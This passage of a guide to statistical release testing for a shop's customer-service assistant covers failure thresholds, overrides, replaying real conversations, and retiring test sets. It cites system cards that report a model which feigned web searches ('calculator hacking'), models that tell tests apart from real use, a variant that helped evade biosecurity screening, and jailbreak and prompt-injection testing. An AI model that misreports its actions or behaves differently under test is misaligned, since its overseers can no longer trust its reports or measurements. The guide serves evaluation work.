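The team could also choose cases it knows its assistant handles well. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi responds to Anthropic's near-perfect results by arguing that if a model passes every test for some property, testers should either presume that it has the property or accept that they needed better tests. Rerunning the test is another way around the rule. A version that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 cases in one attempt, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts.

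One solution is for the team to choose the upper bound first and let the number of cases determine how many failures it allows. Each of these plans accepts a version with a 1% failure rate about 5% of the time:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of accepting a version that fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% |

Under this approach, a team that writes more cases is less likely to block a good version, so it no longer has a reason to keep the set small. The drawback is that the shop would need at least three times as many clearly bad cases as it has now.

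Defenders of the zero-failure rule can reply that a confirmed failure matters beyond its effect on the failure rate. If the assistant reveals an address in a test, the team knows of a request that makes it do so, and a fraudster may find the same one. Even if the failure is within the limit, the team should find the cause and try to fix it before release. A short delay is justified if the failure could put someone in danger.

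Limits can also depend on severity, as they do in acceptance sampling. The shop might allow no disclosures of personal data and no payments to strangers, but accept one small refund that the rules forbid if it went to the right customer. It has to set these limits before the run, like any other pass criterion. Splitting the tier weakens the evidence for each group because each has fewer cases. If 50 of the 100 cases test for disclosures and none fails, the upper bound for disclosures is 5.8%, rather than the 3% that 100 such cases would give.

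Zero failures is not yet realistic for some tests. In Anthropic's comparison, no Claude model refused more than 88.5% of the harmful coding requests. Anthropic runs these tests on the model alone, without the other safeguards it adds in its products.

The shop has an easier problem because it can prevent some forbidden responses with ordinary code. Its payment software can reject any refund to a card other than the original, and the order lookup can withhold the address until the customer passes the identity check. The shop should then run the clearly bad cases on the whole application, including these safeguards. A refund to the wrong card would almost certainly mean that the code was broken, so a limit of zero failures would rarely block a good version by chance. For forbidden responses that code cannot prevent, such as a false promise that a refund is on its way, the shop still needs enough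 cases to support its chosen upper bound.

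## Making the release decision and keeping the set current

The shop now needs one rule that combines the limits for each tier. It will release a version only if it gives no forbidden responses on the 100 clearly bad cases, has no more than 4 confirmed failures on the 300 easy cases, and wrongly refuses no more than 3 of the 100 matched harmless requests. People must also review its replies to the contested cases. A version must meet every condition, so a good result on one tier cannot make up for a bad result on another.

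Before anyone runs the new version, the team writes down the release rule, the version number of the test set and the names of the people who will decide.

### What each result triggers

Some results should stop a release, while others only call for a closer look:

| Result | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| A confirmed forbidden response on any tier | Blocks the release |
| Five or more confirmed failures on easy cases | Blocks the release |
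| Four or more wrong refusals of matched harmless requests | Blocks the release |
| One to four confirmed failures on easy cases | Investigates whether they share a cause |
| A flagged reply that nobody has read yet | Investigates before deciding |
| A lower score on the development set | Investigates, but does not delay the release |
| Reviewers prefer the old version's replies on contested cases by 15 cases or more | Asks the policy's owner to review the change |

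The first row covers every tier, including replies below the floor on contested cases.

The rule blocks version B because it fails both the clearly bad and the easy tier, and version A because it gave one forbidden response. The shop can run these two tiers first so that its reviewers don't have to read the contested replies of a version that is already blocked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example of the "investigate" step. On a set of difficult conversations, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4o in several categories. OpenAI attributed three of the drops to noise and found two statistically significant. Researchers read the replies behind one of those two, on sexual exploitation, and judged that they broke the policy but were of low severity. OpenAI released the model and promised improvements. A shop can sort its own results this way, but it should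 decide beforehand which categories can block a release, because it is tempting to judge failures "low severity" when a launch date is close.

### Repairing version A

Suppose version A's forbidden response was to give a delivery address to someone who had failed the identity check. The shop changes the order lookup to withhold addresses until the customer passes the check. Because the assistant uses the order lookup in nearly every conversation, the change could break something unrelated to addresses. The shop has to rerun every tier and the matched harmless cases, not only the case that failed.

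In the first rerun, the repaired version gives no forbidden responses but wrongly refuses seven of the matched harmless requests. The lookup has been withholding addresses from account holders who passed the check earlier in the same conversation. The shop fixes this and runs everything again. The new version now wrongly refuses two harmless requests, fails two easy cases and gives no forbidden responses. Its replies to the contested cases have hardly changed, so the shop can release it.

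If the application now passes the case it failed, that shows only that the repair works for that case. The developers have read the case and may have made the repair fit its exact wording instead of fixing the underlying fault. A few new requests for an address, worded differently and written by someone who did not work on the repair, would be better evidence.

Outside testers found a similar problem in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with a separate layer of biological safeguards turned off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated variant refused every request on that test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start, so the fault affected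 only one layer of protection. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

### How often the rule blocks a good version

Each extra condition is another chance to block a good version by bad luck. Suppose a version gives a forbidden response to 0.1% of dangerous requests, passes 99.5% of easy ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the matched harmless ones:

| Condition | Chance that this version meets it |
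|---|---|
| No forbidden responses in 100 cases | 90.5% |
| At most 4 failures in 300 easy cases | 98.2% |
| Both of these | 88.8% |
| At most 3 wrong refusals in 100 matched cases | 98.2% |
| All three | 87.2% |

The limits on clearly bad and easy cases together would block this version about 11% of the time, or about 13% with the matched cases added. A team that releases an equally good version every month should expect one or two mistaken blocks a year. This seems acceptable, since a block usually delays the release by a few days and a leaked address can't be taken back.

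Most of the mistaken blocks come from the zero-failure condition. If the shop wrote 60 more clearly bad cases and allowed one failure in 160, the upper bound would still be about 3%, but the good version would meet the condition 98.9% of the time. The clearly bad and easy tiers together would then block it only about 3% of the time.

If the shop divided the tiers more finely, it would block more good versions. With 20 groups, each with a limit that a good version misses 5% of the time, it would block a good version 64% of the time.

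### Running the test until it passes

A version that gives a forbidden response to 2% of dangerous requests has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100 cases in a new clearly bad set. If the team retests the same version on 100 new cases after each failure, the chance that it passes within three attempts is 35%, so a report that mentions only the last run is misleading.

Reusing the same 100 cases causes a different problem. If the version fails two of them every time, the team may fix only those two and leave the underlying fault. The next run will then show no failures, but customers who phrase the request differently will still get the forbidden response.

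The rule should therefore allow one run per version, and another only after a change that could plausibly fix the failure. Moving a comma in the instructions does not count. The team should record every run, including those it stopped early. It can discard a run if the order database was down, but it should decide this from the server's records before looking at the results.

If the shop wants to allow three attempts, it can make each one harder to pass by using about 150 fresh cases instead of 100. The 2% version would still have only about a 13% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

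### Overriding a block

The shop may sometimes have good reason to release a version that the rule blocks. Suppose version B is already serving customers when version A gives its one forbidden response. If 1% of requests are dangerous, as assumed earlier, B gives about 80 forbidden responses per 100,000 requests and A about 10. Blocking A would leave customers with the worse assistant. The shop could instead release A and have staff handle all questions about addresses until the repair is ready.

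The person responsible for meeting the release date should not approve the override. For a block on the easy tier, the head of customer service is a sensible choice, because that department will deal with the complaints. For a forbidden response, the shop should require two signatures, one from whoever is responsible for preventing that kind of harm, such as the head of data protection or fraud, and one from a senior manager outside the project.

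Anyone who overrides a blocked release should record which cases failed, what the assistant replied and how many runs the team made. They should also record why they think release is better than delay, what will limit the harm in the meantime, and when the permission expires. A temporary exception needs an expiry date because people can easily forget the reason for it while it is still in force. If the shop overrides a third of its blocks, its limits are probably too strict, and it should change them openly before the next run.

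Correcting a faulty test also needs a record, although it is not an override. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reports a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, below an earlier model's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from translation requests that contained disallowed content but did not break its policies. It left the score in the table and explained it in a note.

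However, the team should not assume that the test is at fault until someone has investigated. OpenAI also suggested that false alarms might explain some of GPT-5.5's worse results on misleading users, and planned to look into it. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, an outside commentary despite its title, argues that a developer without time to check its test should assume the worst until it does. This is a good default for a release gate, because accepting an untested explanation overrides the gate without anyone having to sign off on the override.

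### The EU rule on thresholds

For some applications, the law also requires limits to be set in advance. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them before they go on sale or into use, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and suit the system's purpose. The Act does not set the figures. A provider could choose, for example, an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

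High-risk systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as judging whether someone is creditworthy, and safety components in regulated products such as machinery. A refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but it might if the shop also let it decide which customers could pay in instalments.

The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but did not amend Article 9. The political agreement behind it moved the start dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act*. The European Commission can also limit the requirement for some regulated products if existing law protects people at least as well.

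### Why test failure rates are not production rates

Version B gives a forbidden response in 8% of clearly bad cases. This doesn't mean that 8% of customers would get one, because the shop chose those cases for being dangerous, and most customers make routine requests, such as returning a kettle.

OpenAI has the same problem with a set it calls Production Benchmarks, whose name suggests that it measures ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the set represents challenging examples from real conversations, and that OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. The error rates therefore do not represent average traffic. The same card introduces a pilot test that tries to estimate those rates, so OpenAI has now used three kinds of test for disallowed content:

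| | Standard evaluation | Production Benchmarks | Representative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Requests for disallowed content | Difficult conversations based on real use | A broad sample of recent conversations |
| Typical result | Close to perfect for recent models | GPT-5.5 avoids harassment in 82.2% of cases | GPT-5.4 avoids harassment in an estimated 99.9534% of replies |
| Main use | Checking basic refusals | Comparing models on hard cases | Estimating how common a problem will be |

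The 17.8% failure rate on the hard set is almost 400 times the 0.0466% estimated for ordinary use. The two figures come from different models, but the choice of prompts explains far more of the gap than the difference between models does.

Dividing the failure rate on hard prompts by a fixed number gives the rate on ordinary traffic only if the hard prompts raise every model's failure rate by the same factor. OpenAI uses this method in a test of whether a user's name leads to stereotyped replies. It chose more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and divides the result by ten. But a new version may improve on the hard cases and get worse on common ones, and dividing by ten would then wrongly predict an improvement on ordinary traffic.

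### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI based the representative estimates on conversations users had with GPT-5.2, after removing identifying details. It deleted the last reply in each conversation, had GPT-5.4 write a new one, and used automatic graders to label the results. The estimate of 99.9534% means about 47 replies in 100,000 would break the harassment policy. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower because the test leaves out the other safeguards in its products.

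Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in full in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the rates after release, although they had updated their software in the meantime.

The replayed conversations predicted large changes much better than the hard set did. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases. The hard set did so in 7, which is hardly better than guessing, even though OpenAI's hard prompts also come from real use.

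The estimates of exact rates were less impressive. They were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real product.

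A simpler forecast assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The replay was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the replay was closer in 8 of those. A developer can't know before release which rates will change that much, so the replay is most useful as a warning of large changes.

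Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to detect. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

An assistant that can act needs extra care, because if the shop replayed old conversations with the live payment system connected, it would refund people a second time. The shop needs a copy of its order records as they stood on the day of each conversation, and a stand-in for the payment system. Williams and colleagues similarly used a language model to imitate the tools of OpenAI's own programming agents. At first, a model asked to pick the real conversation from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could also consult the original conversation, the code as it stood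 at the time and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

### How OpenAI has used the estimates

OpenAI treated the GPT-5.4 pilot mainly as a check for regressions. By the time of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was publishing forecasts per 100,000 turns of conversation. It compared replays by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 so that faults in the test software would affect both. The forecast for disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while that for disallowed replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

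OpenAI accepted the rise because the absolute rate was still low and, in its judgement, the model met its safety bar. Readers can see the size of the increase and the reason for accepting it, so they can disagree with the decision. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test and didn't correct for the number of categories. At its threshold, up to one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed, so either shift could be due to chance.

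In September 2026, OpenAI used the method to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave as a programming agent for its own staff. On more than 54,000 simulated tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that this is weaker evidence about outside customers, who use the model differently.

These forecasts have not replaced the hard set, because a broad sample contains few rare events. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on challenging prompts. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

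Outside commentary on the system cards supports keeping both. *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* takes the row of near-perfect estimates as a sign that the model is not much worse than the last one, but of little else. It quotes a commenter, Wyatt Walls, who recalls that OpenAI's o1 scored 99% against real-world jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), yet people quickly found new ones. *GPT-5.5 The System Card* approves of the Production Benchmarks because they are hard enough to leave room for improvement in some scores.

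The refund assistant shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If the shop replayed 2,000 random requests, about 20 would be dangerous, and we would expect version B to give one or two forbidden responses. In about one such replay in five, it would give none. In a run of 100 clearly bad cases, B would give none only about one time in 4,000. But the clearly bad cases cannot show how many customers will receive a forbidden response, or reveal a new fault in ordinary refunds that nobody thought to test.

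### Adding and moving cases

After a release, the shop should add every confirmed failure to the test set, with the customer's details removed. This stops an old fault from returning unnoticed. It also makes the set harder over time, so the pass rate may fall from one year to the next even if the assistant has improved.

New cases taken from failures also bias the comparison in favour of the next version. Suppose the shop adds 20 conversations in which the assistant went wrong, and each fault appears in only half of runs. The old version has 20 recorded failures, while an equally good new version would fail about ten. The shop should therefore rerun the old version on these cases before comparing the two. *GPT-5.5 The System Card* makes this criticism of OpenAI's test of factual errors, which uses conversations where users had caught earlier models making mistakes.

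Cases also need to move between tiers when the policy changes. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, the coat returned on day 34 is no longer contested, and a request on day 60 should replace the one on day 30 as a test of the limit. Someone should search the whole set for cases affected by each change, because an outdated expected answer will make a correct assistant fail.

Hard but settled cases move to the easy tier as the assistant comes to handle them reliably. A clearly bad case should stay in its tier even if every version of the assistant passes it, because it was placed there for its severity. The shop should move cases only between releases and number each edition of the set.

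### Keeping some cases unseen

Developers who read a test case tend to fix that case rather than the underlying problem, so the shop can have someone outside the development team keep a third of each tier hidden and report only the number of failures, unless a failure blocks a release. If the assistant passes 99% of the easy cases that developers have seen but only 93% of the hidden ones, the fixes are probably too specific to the cases they saw.

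The hidden part gives weaker evidence on its own because it is smaller. With about 33 hidden clearly bad cases and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9%. When developers have to read a hidden case to fix a fault, it is no longer hidden, and the shop needs to write a replacement.

OpenAI has had the same problem. In the GPT-5.4 card, it warns that two tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, come from the same data it used for training. The results therefore do not show how the model handles new attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a separate attacking model write half of the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests, and did not use that attacker to make training data. After it finished training Astra, it also built several tests of whether the model respects restrictions.

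### Retiring a set

A set stops being useful for comparing versions when they all pass it. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect on its Standard evaluation, and small differences between them were noise. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing those results and use the Production Benchmarks instead. The newer set is deliberately harder and has longer conversations, with several messages on each side.

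Replacement test sets can quickly become too easy. The GPT-5 reasoning model resisted at least 99.5% of attacks in every category of OpenAI's older jailbreak test, and by March 2026 OpenAI had switched to attackers that adapt over several messages. In September it dropped two prompt injection tests that recent models had nearly mastered. Astra already scored 99.79% and 99.99% on the two replacement tests.

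Poor grading, as well as difficulty, can be a reason to withdraw a test. In April 2026, OpenAI decided to drop two tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. People who read the disputed results found that the graders often did not match what the tests were meant to measure. OpenAI plans to bring the tests back when it has better graders.

The shop should be slower to discard its own saturated cases, because they can still catch a broken version. If the set becomes too expensive to run, the shop should first remove cases that are near-copies of others.

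When a test set is replaced, new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and data change between system cards, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. In the hard set, for example, it merged "hate" with "harassment" and renamed "violence" as "gore". Its harassment estimate was about 47 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this difference may not reflect a fivefold improvement. OpenAI had changed its test software so much that it could not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

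To keep old and new scores partly comparable, the shop can run the version now in use on both test sets before retiring the old one. If that version passes 99% of the old easy cases and 96% of the new ones, a later version that passes 97% of the new ones is an improvement, even though 97% is lower than the old score of 99%. The shop should also save the old cases, the grader's instructions and a working copy of an earlier version, so that it can repeat the comparison if someone questions it.
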